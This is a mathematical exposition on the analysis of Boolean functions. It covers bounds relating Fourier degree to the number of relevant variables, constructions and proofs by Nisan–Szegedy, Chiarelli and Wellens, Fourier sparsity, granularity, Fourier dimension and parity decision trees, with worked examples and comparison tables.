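Each of the n coefficients now has square 1/n, so the squares sum to 1, as they would for a Boolean-valued function. The total influence is 1, equal to the degree. O'Donnell (2021) states the total influence formula for all real-valued functions, so the first half of the proof holds unchanged.

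The lemma also holds here. The difference for each input is the constant 1/√n, which has degree 0 and is nonzero at every setting, so by this measure every input matters as often as possible.

The next step of the proof fails. For a Boolean-valued function, D² is always 0 or 1, so its mean is the share of settings where D isn't zero. Here D² is 1/n everywhere, so each influence is 1/n instead of 1. With 10,000 inputs, flipping any one of them always changes the output, but half the change is 0.01, so the influence is 0.0001. The 10,000 influences add up to exactly 1, so a total of 1 no longer limits the function to one relevant variable.

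Rescaling the function doesn't make the theorem apply, because any factor large enough to raise each influence to the minimum the proof needs also raises their total. The proof requires any change in the output to have a minimum size relative to the overall size of the outputs. Two-valued outputs meet this requirement, and so does any fixed finite set of possible outputs, with a different constant in the bound on the number of variables. A score that can change by arbitrarily small amounts has no such minimum.

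## How many variables a Boolean function of given degree can have

Nisan and Szegedy's limit of d · 2ᵈ⁻¹ relevant variables is exact for degrees 1 and 2. At degree 3 it allows 12 variables, but the true maximum is 10. For high degrees the limit is too large by a factor that grows with d. The maximum is between 1.5 · 2ᵈ − 2 and 4.394 · 2ᵈ, but its exact value in that range is unknown.

### Decision trees

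A decision tree computes a Boolean function by reading one input at a time. Each value it reads determines which input it reads next, and its depth is the largest number of inputs it reads before giving an output. To get as many variables as possible from a tree of depth d, we can use a new variable at every node and output the last value read. The tree then has 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵈ⁻¹ = 2ᵈ − 1 variables, all of them relevant.

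Chiarelli and colleagues describe the same function recursively. Let f and g be two copies of the tree of depth d − 1, on separate variables, and let z be a new 0/1 variable. The function

z · f + (1 − z) · g

outputs f when z is 1 and g when z is 0. Multiplying by z or 1 − z adds one to the degree, so the function has degree d. The number of variables doubles and then rises by one, which gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on.

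The tree's total influence is (d + 1)/2, which for high degrees is roughly half the limit of d. The variable at the top has influence ½, because the two halves of the tree disagree on half of the settings. The two variables below it have influence ¼ each, the next four have ⅛ each, and so on, so each of the d − 1 levels above the bottom adds up to ½. The bottom level adds up to 1, because the output is always one of its variables.

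### A construction with half as many variables again

A better construction uses two new variables at each step instead of one. In ±1 coding, let F be the function of degree d − 1, and form

½(s + t) · F(x) + ½(s − t) · F(y)

where x and y stand for two separate groups of variables. If s and t are equal, the output is s · F(x). If they differ, it is s · F(y). The degree still rises by only one, but the number of variables doubles and then rises by two. Starting from a single variable, this gives 1, 4, 10, 22 and 46 variables for degrees 1 to 5, or 3 · 2ᵈ⁻¹ − 2 in general. The degree-2 case is the function of four variables that reaches Nisan and Szegedy's limit.

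Ihringer credits the construction to Tarannikov, who published it in 2000 in terms of resilient functions. Chiarelli and colleagues rediscovered it almost two decades later and report that Shinkar and Tal had independently noticed something similar.

For degree 3, we need two copies of the four-variable function:

P = ½(x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₄ − x₂x₄)

Q = ½(y₁y₃ + y₂y₃ + y₁y₄ − y₂y₄)

The function of ten variables is then

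f = ½(s + t) · P + ½(s − t) · Q

P and Q output only −1 and +1, so f does too. Multiplying f out gives 16 terms, each with three inputs and a coefficient of ¼ or −¼.

This function has ten variables rather than twelve because two of them, s and t, have more than the minimum influence. Each of the eight variables in P and Q appears in four terms, so it has influence 4/16 = ¼, the minimum for degree 3. But s and t each appear in eight terms and have influence ½. The total influence is 3, the most that degree 3 allows, and s and t account for 1 of that, as much as four variables with the minimum influence.

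At higher degrees too, the pair s and t at the top has a combined influence of 1. The four variables in the pairs one step down also have a combined influence of 1, as do the eight in the pairs below those, and so on down to the 2ᵈ⁻¹ single variables at the bottom. The total influence therefore reaches the maximum of d, but much of it comes from a few influential variables near the top.

All of these functions output −1 and +1 equally often. In *Low-degree colorings without non-essential arguments*, Krotov (2024) constructs unbalanced functions that are regular, meaning that all settings with the same output have the same number of single flips that change it. One family is true on a quarter of the settings and has 7 · 2ᶜ⁻¹ − 4 relevant variables at degree 2c, so ten variables at degree 4. This number still grows exponentially with the degree, but much more slowly than 2ᵈ. The regularity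 is the hard part to achieve, because without it we could take the AND of any balanced function and one new variable, which is true on a quarter of the settings and has a degree only one higher.

### Exact values for degrees 1 to 3

We have a complete list of the degree-2 functions, which Ihringer traces to a 1991 cryptography paper by Camion, Carlet, Charpin and Sendrier. The version below follows a description by Filmus. It uses 0/1 coding and treats functions as the same if they differ only in the names of the inputs or in which state of an input or the output we call 1.

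| Function | Polynomial | Relevant variables |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 |
| Single input | x | 1 |
| AND | xy | 2 |
| Exactly one of two | x + y − 2xy | 2 |
| y if x is 1, otherwise z | xy + z − xz | 3 |
| All three equal | 1 − x − y − z + xy + xz + yz | 3 |
| x, y, z, w in order, rising or falling | 1 − y − z + xy + yz + zw − xw | 4 |

A Boolean function of degree 2 must be one of the functions in the last five rows, even if it is defined on a million inputs. The last row is the four-variable function again. In ±1 coding, it equals +1 when its inputs are in order, as in 0, 0, 1, 1, and −1 when they aren't, as in 0, 1, 0, 0. Its expansion is ½xy + ½yz + ½zw − ½xw, which has the same form as P.

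A Boolean function of degree 3 can depend on at most 10 variables. The construction gives 10 and Nisan and Szegedy's limit is 12, so only 11 and 12 were in doubt. There are 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ Boolean functions of twelve inputs, too many to check individually. According to Ihringer, Kirienko classified the degree-3 functions by computer, in work published with Tarannikov in 2001, and Zverev classified them by hand in a 2008 paper.

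For degree 4, the construction shows that the maximum is at least 22, and Nisan and Szegedy's theorem shows that it is at most 32. Ihringer writes that exact values are unknown for degrees above 4, which suggests that the value for degree 4 is known, but the survey does not give it.

### Removing the factor of d

The factor of d in Nisan and Szegedy's limit comes from their bound on total influence. Chiarelli and colleagues removed this factor by replacing influence with a different weight.

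Let degᵢ be the number of variables in the largest term that contains xᵢ. Give each relevant variable xᵢ the weight 2^(−degᵢ) and each irrelevant variable the weight 0. In a function of degree d, every relevant variable has weight at least 2⁻ᵈ. So if the weights add up to W, there are at most W · 2ᵈ relevant variables. To bound their number by a constant times 2ᵈ, it's enough to show that W is always below some constant, whatever the degree.

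The proof fixes some inputs and looks at the resulting functions. Fixing xⱼ gives a function f₀ for xⱼ = 0 and a function f₁ for xⱼ = 1. The weight of any other input xᵢ in f is at most the average of its weights in f₀ and f₁. There are two cases to check for a relevant xᵢ.

- xᵢ is relevant in both f₀ and f₁. Fixing an input can shorten terms or make them cancel, but it never makes a term longer. The weight of xᵢ in f₀ and in f₁ is therefore at least its weight in f.
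- xᵢ is relevant in only one of them, say f₁. Since f = xⱼf₁ + (1 − xⱼ)f₀, every term of f with xᵢ comes from xⱼf₁. The largest such term has one more input than in f₁, so the weight of xᵢ in f is half its weight in f₁. Its weight in f₀ is 0, so this is exactly the average.

Repeating the argument extends it to any number of fixed inputs, with the average taken over all the ways to fix them.

Now choose a set H that contains at least one input from every term of size d, and make H as small as possible. Each input in H then appears in a term of size d, so it has weight 2⁻ᵈ. Once we fix all the inputs in H, no term of size d survives, and the functions that remain have degree at most d − 1. If W(d) is the largest total weight of any Boolean function of degree at most d, this gives

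W(d) ≤ |H| · 2⁻ᵈ + W(d − 1)

In the ten-variable function, every term contains s or t, so H can be {s, t}. Each variable has weight ⅛, for a total of 1.25, of which s and t contribute 0.25. Fixing s and t leaves P or Q, possibly with its sign reversed, and each of these has four variables of weight ¼, for a total of 1. Since 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, the inequality is an equality here.

### How large H has to be

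The bound on H uses another measure of a function, its block sensitivity. At a given setting of the inputs, a block is a group of inputs that changes the output when all of them are flipped together. The block sensitivity of f, written bs(f), is the largest number of blocks, no two sharing an input, that f has at any single setting. For the AND of ten inputs it is 10, because when all ten are true, flipping any one of them changes the output.

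We can build H by choosing terms of size d one at a time, each sharing no input with those already chosen, until no such term remains. H is the set of all inputs in the chosen terms. Every other term of size d shares an input with a chosen term, so H hits every term of size d. H may not be the smallest set that does this, but its size is an upper bound on the smallest size.

Let M be one of the chosen terms, and fix all the inputs outside M to any values. M remains in the function, because only a larger term could produce another copy of M to cancel it, and there are no larger terms. The remaining function of M's inputs is therefore not constant, so from any setting we can change the output by flipping some of the inputs in M. Every chosen term contains such a block, so there are at most bs(f) chosen terms, and |H| ≤ d · bs(f). Chiarelli and colleagues credit this argument to unpublished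 work by Nisan and Smolensky.

Nisan and Szegedy proved that bs(f) is at most 2d², so |H| is at most 2d³. Chiarelli and colleagues remove the factor of 2 by replacing each input of f with a separate copy of f. This squares both the degree and the minimum size of H, and further substitutions raise them to higher powers. If some function needed an H larger than d³, the ratio of |H| to the cube of the degree would grow with each substitution and eventually exceed 2, contradicting the 2d³ bound.

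With |H| ≤ d³, adding up the inequality for every degree gives

W ≤ 1/2 + 8/4 + 27/8 + 64/16 + … = 26

The terms of this sum are i³/2ⁱ, so it converges to 26, and 26 · 2ᵈ is a valid bound for every degree. For low degrees, W ≤ d/2 is a better bound. It holds because a variable's weight is at most half its influence. Each extra degree adds ½ to this bound, and i³/2ⁱ first drops below ½ at i = 12, so we use d/2 up to degree 11 and the sum from degree 12 onwards. This gives 5.5 + 1.114, or about 6.614. A Boolean function of degree d therefore has at most 6.614 · 2ᵈ relevant variables.

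### Wellens's improvements

This argument gives a loose bound because it allows for the largest possible H at every degree. Wellens showed in 2019 that H can't be that large every time. Suppose H consists of the inputs of ℓ chosen terms. After we fix these inputs, any blocks in the remaining function are also blocks in f, and each of the ℓ terms contains a further block. So fixing H lowers the block sensitivity by at least ℓ. A function that needs a large H at one degree therefore has less block sensitivity left and needs a smaller H later. Keeping track of this reduces the constant from 6.614 to 5.078.

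Wellens then found tighter upper bounds on block sensitivity at low degrees, where the sum has its largest terms. Suppose a function of degree d has b blocks at some setting. We treat each block as a single input and code the values so that this setting is all zeros and the output there is 0. Let p(k) be the average output over settings with k ones. Then p is a polynomial in k of degree at most d, with p(0) = 0, p(1) = 1 and p(k) between 0 and 1 for every integer k from 0 to b.

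At degree 2, the first two conditions mean that p(k) = k + c(k² − k) for some number c. Because p(2) = 2 + 2c can't exceed 1, c is at most −½. Then p(4) = 4 + 12c is at most −2, so four blocks are impossible. Three are possible, since flipping any one of three equal inputs changes whether all three are equal. For higher degrees, Wellens had a computer check whether a suitable polynomial exists. The results limit block sensitivity to 6 at degree 3 and 10 at degree 4, where the general bound of d² gives 9 and 16. These limits lower the constant to 4.416.

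Wellens (2020), in *Relationships between the number of inputs and other complexity measures*, simplified the proof by fixing the inputs of one term of size d at a time. Each step lowers the block sensitivity by at least one, though it may not lower the degree. The paper also shows that bs(f) is at most √(2/3) · d² + 1 for every degree d, which lowers the constant to 4.394.

That was still the best bound for two-valued inputs when Valyuzhenich reviewed the problem in September 2026. The same method is unlikely to bring the constant down to 1.5. Wellens estimated in 2019 that even if block sensitivity never exceeds d^1.63, the fastest growth anyone has found, the method would still give a constant of about 3.96.

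The new bound doesn't help at low degrees. Since d · 2ᵈ⁻¹ is the same as (d/2) · 2ᵈ, a constant of 4.394 is smaller only when d is at least 9. Wellens's 2019 calculation also gives a separate constant for each degree up to 14, and these first improve on Nisan and Szegedy at degree 8. The best of these results are:

| Degree | Variables in the construction | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
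| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 22 | 32 |
| 5 | 46 | 80 |
| 6 | 94 | 192 |
| 7 | 190 | 448 |
| 8 | 382 | 1,008 |
| 9 | 766 | about 2,097 |
| 10 | 1,534 | about 4,304 |

The range is narrower for monotone functions, in which turning an input on never turns the output off. Wellens proved in 2020 that such functions of degree d have at most 1.325 · 2ᵈ relevant variables. For high degrees, this bound is at least 11% below the number of variables in the general construction, so the functions with the most variables can't be monotone.

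### Variables read on one input and variables relevant overall

A complete decision tree of depth 10 with a different variable at every node has 1,023 relevant variables, but it reads only ten of them on any one input. Someone who examined a single output could correctly explain it using those ten variables without learning anything about the other 1,013.

The bottom level of the tree has 512 variables, and each setting leads to only one of them, so seeing them all requires examining at least 512 settings. If the settings are chosen at random, it takes about 3,500 on average, because many lead to a variable already seen.

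The ten-variable function of degree 3 behaves similarly. We compute its output by reading five of the ten variables: s and t, then two that select from P or Q, then one more. At every setting, exactly three single flips change the output, though which three depends on the setting. Flipping xᵢ changes the output by twice the sum of the terms containing xᵢ. Adding these changes over all ten variables counts each term three times, so the total is six times the output. Each flip that changes the output contributes twice the output, so there must be three such flips.

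A certificate for a setting of the inputs is a set of inputs whose values in that setting guarantee the function's output, whatever the other inputs are. The certificate complexity of a function is the smallest number C such that every setting has a certificate of at most C inputs. For the AND of ten inputs, a single false input is a certificate when the output is false, but the only certificate when the output is true is all ten inputs, so C = 10.

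The inputs that a decision tree of depth d reads on the way to an output form a certificate, so the certificate complexity C is at most d. A function can have more variables for a given C than for a given depth. A tree of depth d has at most 2^d − 1 variables, while Wellens's 2020 upper bound for certificate complexity C is ½ · 4^C, which is 32 variables for C = 3 and 524,288 for C = 10.

The proof resembles the one for degree. For a relevant variable xᵢ, we take each pair of settings that differ only in xᵢ and have different outputs, and add the sizes of their smallest certificates. If m is the largest such sum, xᵢ has weight 2⁻ᵐ. Since m is at most 2C, every weight is at least 4⁻ᶜ, so it's enough to show that the weights add up to at most ½. As before, the weight of a variable is at most its average weight after we fix other inputs.

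Take the smallest certificate at any setting of the function, with c inputs, and fix those inputs in all 2ᶜ ways. Each of the c inputs has weight at most 4⁻ᶜ (now with lower-case c in the exponent), because no setting has a smaller certificate. At least one of the remaining functions is constant and has total weight 0. If the others have a total of at most ½, then

W ≤ c · 4⁻ᶜ + ½(1 − 2⁻ᶜ)

The product c · 2⁻ᶜ is at most ½ for every whole number c, so c · 4⁻ᶜ is at most ½ · 2⁻ᶜ, and W is at most ½. The result follows by induction, starting with functions of one variable.

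Wegener's monotone address function shows that the base of 4 is necessary. One version has 21 address inputs and one data input for each of the 352,716 ways to choose 10 of them. The output is true if at least 11 address inputs are on and false if at most 9 are on. If exactly 10 are on, the output equals the data input for those 10.

This function has 352,737 relevant variables, but every output has a certificate of at most 12 inputs. If the output is true, the certificate can be either 11 address inputs that are on, or ten that are on together with their data input. If the output is false, it can be either 12 address inputs that are off, or 11 that are off together with the data input for the other ten, if that data input is off. Choosing such a certificate requires already knowing the setting. Without that knowledge, the obvious procedure reads all 21 address inputs and sometimes a data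 input.

Simon proved in 1983 that if at most s single-variable flips change a Boolean function's output at every setting of the variables, the function has at most s · 4ˢ relevant variables. Wellens conjectures that the factor of s is unnecessary, as it is for monotone functions.

Low degree also limits how many variables must be read on any one setting. Wellens's version of a theorem by Midrijanis shows that every Boolean function of degree d has a decision tree of depth at most √(2/3) · d³ + d. At degree 10 this bound is 826, whereas the construction has 1,534 relevant variables. The bound is probably far above the true maximum, since a tree for that construction needs to read at most 19 variables on any setting.

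## What few Fourier coefficients imply for a Boolean function

A low-degree Boolean function can depend on only a limited number of variables, which also limits its sparsity, but only loosely. At degree 3 it can depend on at most 10 variables, which form 176 products of at most three variables, counting the constant. But no Boolean function of degree 3 has more than 16 Fourier terms.

A Boolean function with few Fourier terms need not have low degree or few relevant variables, because the parity of all n inputs has one term but degree n and n relevant variables. But having few terms does restrict the coefficients and limit the number of parities the function depends on.

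### From low degree to few terms

Let f have outputs −1 and +1 and degree d, with d at least 1. The function g = (1 − f)/2 is 1 where f is −1 and 0 where f is +1. We write g as its Möbius expansion, the weighted sum of ANDs. Each Möbius coefficient is a sum of outputs of g with plus and minus signs, so it is a whole number. Degree is the same in both codings, so every AND in the expansion has at most d inputs.

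When we convert back to ±1 inputs, an AND of m inputs becomes a sum of 2ᵐ parities with coefficients ±2⁻ᵐ. Since m is at most d, these coefficients and their sums are integer multiples of 2⁻ᵈ. Because f = 1 − 2g, every Fourier coefficient of f is an integer multiple of 2¹⁻ᵈ.

A nonzero coefficient is therefore at least 2¹⁻ᵈ in absolute value, and its square is at least 4¹⁻ᵈ. By Parseval's identity the squares sum to 1, so there are at most 4ᵈ⁻¹ nonzero coefficients. An exercise from MIT OpenCourseWare treats f as a function with whole-number outputs and gets the slightly weaker bound of 4ᵈ, which working with g improves by a factor of 4.

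| Degree | Upper bound on relevant variables | Products of at most d of them | 4ᵈ⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 11 | 4 |
| 3 | 10 | 176 | 16 |
| 4 | 32 | 41,449 | 64 |
| 10 | about 4,304 | about 6 × 10²⁹ | 262,144 |

Some functions reach the bound of 4ᵈ⁻¹ terms. The four-variable function of degree 2 has four terms, and each further step of that construction multiplies the number of terms by four and raises the degree by one. A function reaches the bound only if all its nonzero coefficients are the same size. The AND of ten inputs has degree 10 but only 1,024 terms, because the square of its constant coefficient, 511/512, makes up almost all of the sum of squares that Parseval's identity allows.

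### Functions with one to four terms

If a Boolean function has only one Fourier term, then by Parseval's identity the coefficient must be −1 or +1. The functions with one term are therefore exactly the parities and their negations, including the two constants.

No function with outputs −1 and +1 has exactly two terms, a fact that TIFR, a research institute in Mumbai, sets as a student exercise. Suppose f = a·χ(S) + b·χ(T), where S and T are different and a and b aren't zero. Squaring gives

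f² = a² + b² + 2ab · χ(S)χ(T)

The product χ(S)χ(T) is the parity of the inputs that are in exactly one of S and T, so it isn't constant. But f² is 1 everywhere, so the coefficient of this product in f², 2ab, must be zero, which contradicts a and b both being nonzero.

With three terms, squaring produces three products of pairs. These are different parities, since χ(S)χ(T) = χ(S)χ(U) only if T = U, so none can cancel another and three terms are impossible too. *On a Boolean function without bold folding in the spectrum support* (Tarannikov, 2026) uses a theorem of Titsworth to derive the general rule that whenever two terms of a Boolean function multiply to some parity, at least one other pair must multiply to the same parity.

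Four terms can satisfy this rule, but only in one way. The pairs cancel only if the product of all four parities is 1, every coefficient has size ½, and an odd number of the coefficients are negative. If we take out one of the parities as a common factor, what remains has the form

½ + ½p + ½q − ½pq

where p and q are parities or negated parities. This is the expansion of an AND. So every Boolean function with four terms is the AND of two parities, possibly negated, multiplied by a third. The four-variable function, for example, is sx times the AND of st and xy.

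The parities in a Fourier expansion with few terms can each include any number of inputs. For example, the AND of two parities of 500 inputs each, with no inputs in common, has four Fourier terms, degree 1,000 and 1,000 relevant variables.

These restrictions apply to outputs coded as −1 and +1. If a function returns a single input x, recoding its output as 0 or 1 gives ½ − ½x, which has two terms.

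### Granularity

The granularity of a function is the smallest k such that every Fourier coefficient is a whole multiple of 2⁻ᵏ. The argument about degree showed that a Boolean function of degree d has granularity at most d − 1. In *Testing Fourier Dimensionality and Sparsity*, Gopalan, O'Donnell and colleagues (2011) proved that a Boolean function with s ≥ 2 terms has granularity at most log₂ s − 1, whatever its degree.

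There is a short proof that every coefficient is a whole multiple of 2¹⁻ᵏ, where k is log₂ s rounded down. Suppose some coefficients aren't, and call their terms bad. If there are two or more bad terms, some input appears in at least one of them but not in all. We split the bad terms by whether they contain that input, and keep the smaller group. There are at most s bad terms, so repeating this at most k times leaves only one, which we call T.

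Now set every input to +1 except those we used for the splits. This leaves a function of at most k inputs. Terms of f that contain the same remaining inputs merge into one, and their coefficients add up. Each merged coefficient is an average of at most 2ᵏ numbers that are all −1 or +1. An even number of odd numbers has an even sum, so the average is a whole multiple of 2¹⁻ᵏ. (If there were no splits, it is simply −1 or +1.)

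One of these merged coefficients is a sum that includes the coefficient of T and no other bad coefficient. The sum and all its other terms are whole multiples of 2¹⁻ᵏ, so the coefficient of T is too, which contradicts the assumption that T is bad.

This rules out several more sparsities. With four to seven terms, k is 2 and every coefficient is an integer multiple of ½. Their squares sum to 1, so there must be exactly four terms. With eight to fifteen terms, the coefficients are integer multiples of ¼, and the same arithmetic allows only 8, 10 or 13 terms.

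It also follows that every nonzero coefficient has magnitude at least 2/s. The AND of ten inputs attains this minimum, with coefficients of magnitude 1/512. If a Boolean function has at most 100 terms, all its coefficients are whole multiples of 1/32, so a search that ignored coefficients below 0.03 in magnitude would miss none of the nonzero ones. A real-valued function with 100 terms has no such minimum.

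In the other direction, coefficients of size at least 2⁻ᵏ leave room for at most 4ᵏ terms. Tsang, Xie and Zhang (2015), in *Fourier Sparsity of GF(2) Polynomials*, combine the two bounds:

granularity + 1 ≤ log₂ s ≤ 2 · granularity

The first inequality holds with equality for AND, and the second does for the inner product function. This function groups its inputs into pairs and outputs "true" if both inputs are on in an odd number of pairs. With 1,000 inputs, it has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ terms, each with a coefficient of size 2⁻⁵⁰⁰. The first inequality fails for parities, which have s = 1 and granularity 0.

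### Degree over the two-element field

We can also write a Boolean function with 0/1 inputs and outputs as a sum of ANDs in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. The number of inputs in the largest AND is the function's degree over the two-element field, or its mod-2 degree. For a parity, this sum is b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ, so the mod-2 degree is 1 even when the Fourier degree is 1,000.

The mod-2 degree is never higher than the Fourier degree. The Möbius coefficients of a 0/1-valued function are whole numbers, so we get its mod-2 expansion by keeping only the ANDs with odd coefficients.

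For a Boolean function with s Fourier terms, the mod-2 degree is at most log₂ s, except for parities, which have mod-2 degree 1 and log₂ s = 0. Chistopolskaya and Podolskii (2018), in *Parity Decision Tree Complexity is Greater Than Granularity*, give an argument that uses granularity. They take a largest AND in the mod-2 expansion, with e inputs, and set all the other inputs to 0. The new function's Fourier coefficients are sums of the old ones, so the granularity can't rise. In its mod-2 expansion, the AND of all e remaining inputs has coefficient 1. That coefficient is the sum of all 2ᵉ outputs modulo 2, so the new function is true on an odd number r of input settings.

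With outputs −1 and +1, its average is (2ᵉ − 2r)/2ᵉ, which equals 1 − r/2ᵉ⁻¹. Because r is odd, r/2ᵉ⁻¹ can't be simplified, so the granularity is at least e − 1. The granularity is also at most log₂ s − 1, so e is at most log₂ s.

A Boolean function with 100 Fourier terms thus has mod-2 degree at most 6, however many inputs its terms contain. But a low mod-2 degree doesn't imply low sparsity. The inner product function has mod-2 degree 2, yet it has every possible Fourier term, as Gopalan and colleagues point out.

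### Few parities instead of few inputs

The Fourier dimension of a function is the smallest number of parities of the inputs from which we can compute the output. The AND of two parities, each over a separate set of 500 inputs, has Fourier dimension 2, although it depends on 1,000 inputs.

We can find the Fourier dimension from the expansion. A product of parities is another parity. If every term of f is a product of parities from some small set, the values of those parities determine the output. Conversely, if p independent parities determine the output, we can use them as p of the inputs in a new coordinate system. The function depends only on those p inputs, so all its terms are products of them.

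There are only 2ᵖ such products, so the Fourier dimension is at least log₂ s. It is at most s, because the s terms determine the output. A real-valued function can need all s terms, as the sum of 1,000 inputs does. But in a Boolean function, the products of pairs of terms must cancel when we square the expansion, so many of the terms are products of others.

*Fourier Sparsity and Dimension* (Sanyal, 2019) proves that a Boolean function with s nonzero Fourier coefficients has Fourier dimension at most a constant times √s · log s. The proof uses a lemma from *Fourier sparsity, spectral norm, and the Log-rank conjecture* (Tsang, Wong and colleagues, 2013). By this lemma, we can make the function constant by fixing certain parities to certain values, and the number needed is at most a constant times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. That sum is at most √s by Parseval's identity.

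Fixing a parity merges any two terms whose product is that parity, because they become equal or opposite. If f becomes constant, its non-constant terms must have merged and cancelled, so at most about half as many separate terms remain. Which terms merge depends on which parities we fix, not on their values, so the number of separate terms falls by the same amount for any values. Sanyal repeats this step on whichever resulting function has the most terms, and fixes the chosen parities in all the others too. After a constant times √s · log s parities have been fixed, every resulting function is constant, so those parities determine the output of f.

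Sanyal's first version had a bound proportional to s^(2/3), and Avishay Tal noticed that a more careful analysis lowers it to √s · log s. *Tight Chang's-lemma-type bounds for Boolean functions* (2020) refines the bound using the size of the coefficients, but leaves open whether the logarithm is necessary. *Nearly Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Fourier-Sparse Boolean Functions* (Ye, 2026) cites Sanyal's bound to explain the complexity of an earlier learning method, and replaces that method with one that doesn't need the bound.

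Taking the parities as new inputs gives the function a small junta size but not necessarily a low degree. Tsang, Wong and colleagues cite a function of n inputs that we can compute by reading at most log₂ n + 4 parities, choosing each based on the earlier answers, so its sparsity is at most 256n². But whichever parities we use as the new inputs, an ordinary decision tree for the function must read at least n/4 of them.

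### The address function

The address function shows that the square root in Sanyal's bound is necessary. It has k address inputs and 2ᵏ data inputs, one for each setting of the address inputs, and outputs the data input that the address selects. When k = 1, it returns one of two inputs depending on a third.

Write x for the address inputs and y(a) for the data input at address a. Then

f = Σ [x = a] · y(a), summed over all 2ᵏ addresses a

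where [x = a] is 1 if the address is a and 0 otherwise. Each [x = a] checks that k inputs have given values, so it has 2ᵏ Fourier coefficients, all of size 2⁻ᵏ. Terms for different addresses contain different data inputs, so they can't cancel. In total there are 2ᵏ · 2ᵏ = 4ᵏ terms. The degree is k + 1, so the address function reaches the bound of 4ᵈ⁻¹ as well.

Each [x = a] has a nonzero average, so each data input is itself a term in the expansion. These 2ᵏ terms are linearly independent, so the Fourier dimension is at least 2ᵏ, which is √s. Every product of one address input and one data input is also a term, which adds the k address inputs and makes the dimension exactly 2ᵏ + k. With ten address inputs, the function has 1,048,576 terms but depends on only 1,034 parities.

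Other functions do better by a constant factor, including one that Sanyal credits to Khalyavin, Lobanov and Tarannikov. Another is the previous section's construction with the most relevant variables, which at degree 11 also has 1,048,576 terms but has a Fourier dimension of 2,047.

The address function needs 1,034 parities if we must choose them in advance, but we can compute it by reading only 11 inputs: the ten address inputs and then the data input they select.

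The table below compares the measures for several functions:

| Function | Fourier degree | Sparsity | Granularity | Mod-2 degree | Fourier dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of 1,000 inputs | 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AND of two parities of 500 inputs | 1,000 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Four-variable function | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| AND of ten inputs | 10 | 1,024 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Address function, ten address inputs | 11 | 1,048,576 | 10 | 11 | 1,034 |
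| Inner product of 500 pairs | 1,000 | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 500 | 2 | 1,000 |

### Reading parities one at a time

A parity decision tree works like an ordinary decision tree, except that each step reads the parity of a set of inputs instead of a single input. When two people each hold a string of bits and want to compute f from the XOR of their strings, the log-rank conjecture amounts to the claim that every f with s Fourier terms has a parity decision tree whose depth is at most a fixed power of log s. This connection drove much of the research on sparse Boolean functions.

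Conversely, a function computed by a parity decision tree of depth D has at most 4ᴰ Fourier terms. The tree has at most 2ᴰ leaves, and the path to each leaf checks at most D parities, so each leaf contributes at most 2ᴰ terms.

The best general upper bound on the depth is still a constant times √s. *Parity Decision Trees of Depth $O(4^d \log\|\widehat f\|_1)$ for Boolean Functions* (Zhang, 2026) proves a much better bound for functions of low mod-2 degree. At mod-2 degree 3, for example, the depth is at most 1 + 4.5 log₂ s. This settles the XOR case of the conjecture for mod-2 degrees up to a constant times log log s. Earlier work had covered only constant degrees. The mod-2 degree can be as high as log₂ s, so the conjecture remains open for most of the possible degrees.

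A natural strategy is to read whichever parity merges the most terms. *Refuting approaches to the log-rank conjecture for XOR functions* (Hatami, Hosseini and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where no single parity merges more than a constant times s^(5/6) pairs of terms. Tarannikov constructs functions for which the limit is a constant times √s. If this limit held after every step, the strategy couldn't improve on a depth of √s. But merging can become easier after the first few steps, as it does for the address function, so Tarannikov's result doesn't rule the strategy out.

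More is known when the two people compute f on the bitwise AND of their strings. The conjecture then concerns the number of Möbius terms, and *Quantum-Classical Equivalence for AND-Functions* (2026) describes it as resolved up to a factor of log n.

### Which count bounds which

In the table below, n is the number of inputs, and "none" means there is no limit other than the one set by n. The Boolean-valued column assumes that each output is −1 or +1 and that the degree is at least 1.

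| We know | It limits | Real-valued functions | Boolean-valued functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junta size k | Degree | at most k | at most k |
| Junta size k | Sparsity | at most 2ᵏ | at most 2ᵏ |
| Degree d | Sparsity | at most C(n,0) + … + C(n,d) | at most 4ᵈ⁻¹ |
| Degree d | Junta size | none | at most d · 2ᵈ⁻¹, and at most 4.394 · 2ᵈ |
| Sparsity s | Degree | none | none |
| Sparsity s | Junta size | none | none |
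| Sparsity s | Fourier dimension | at most s | at most a constant times √s · log s, for s ≥ 2 |
| Sparsity s | Size of nonzero coefficients | none | at least 2/s, for s ≥ 2 |

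## What survives when outputs are not exactly Boolean or inputs are restricted

The proof that low degree limits the number of relevant variables also works for any fixed finite set of outputs, with a different constant. But it assumes that the inputs are two-valued and that every combination of input values can occur. Without that assumption, the theorem can fail even for Boolean outputs.

### Outputs with finitely many values

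Let f be a real-valued function of degree d, and let δ be the smallest gap between two different outputs. We can run the influence proof again with two changes.

- The total influence is at most d · Var(f). The constant term adds nothing to the total influence, and the squares of the other coefficients sum to the variance of the output.
- Every relevant variable has influence at least δ²/2ᵈ⁺¹. As before, half the change from a flip is nonzero on at least a 2¹⁻ᵈ share of the settings. Wherever it is nonzero, it now has size at least δ/2, so its square is at least δ²/4.

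Dividing the total by the minimum gives

number of relevant variables ≤ d · 2ᵈ⁺¹ · Var(f)/δ²

For outputs −1 and +1, δ is 2 and the variance is at most 1, so the limit becomes Nisan and Szegedy's d · 2ᵈ⁻¹. The sum of n inputs is the standard counterexample to extending the Boolean theorem to other outputs. Its degree d is 1, δ is 2 and the variance is n, so the limit is n, which is exactly the number of inputs the sum depends on.

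The limit can be very loose, though. For the sum of all pairwise products of 1,000 inputs, δ is 2 and the variance is 499,500, so the limit is 1,998,000 relevant variables, when the function has only 1,000.

Multiplying f by a constant changes Var(f) and δ² by the same factor, so the gap matters only relative to the spread of the outputs. Suppose a score has degree 2, variance 4 and a smallest gap of 0.01. Its standard deviation is 200 times the gap, and it can have at most 2 · 8 · 4/0.0001 = 640,000 relevant variables. This limit is useful only if the function has more inputs than that. Rounding a score to two decimal places makes the gap at least 0.01, but it usually also raises the degree, just as a cutoff turned a sum of degree 1 into a majority vote of degree 3.

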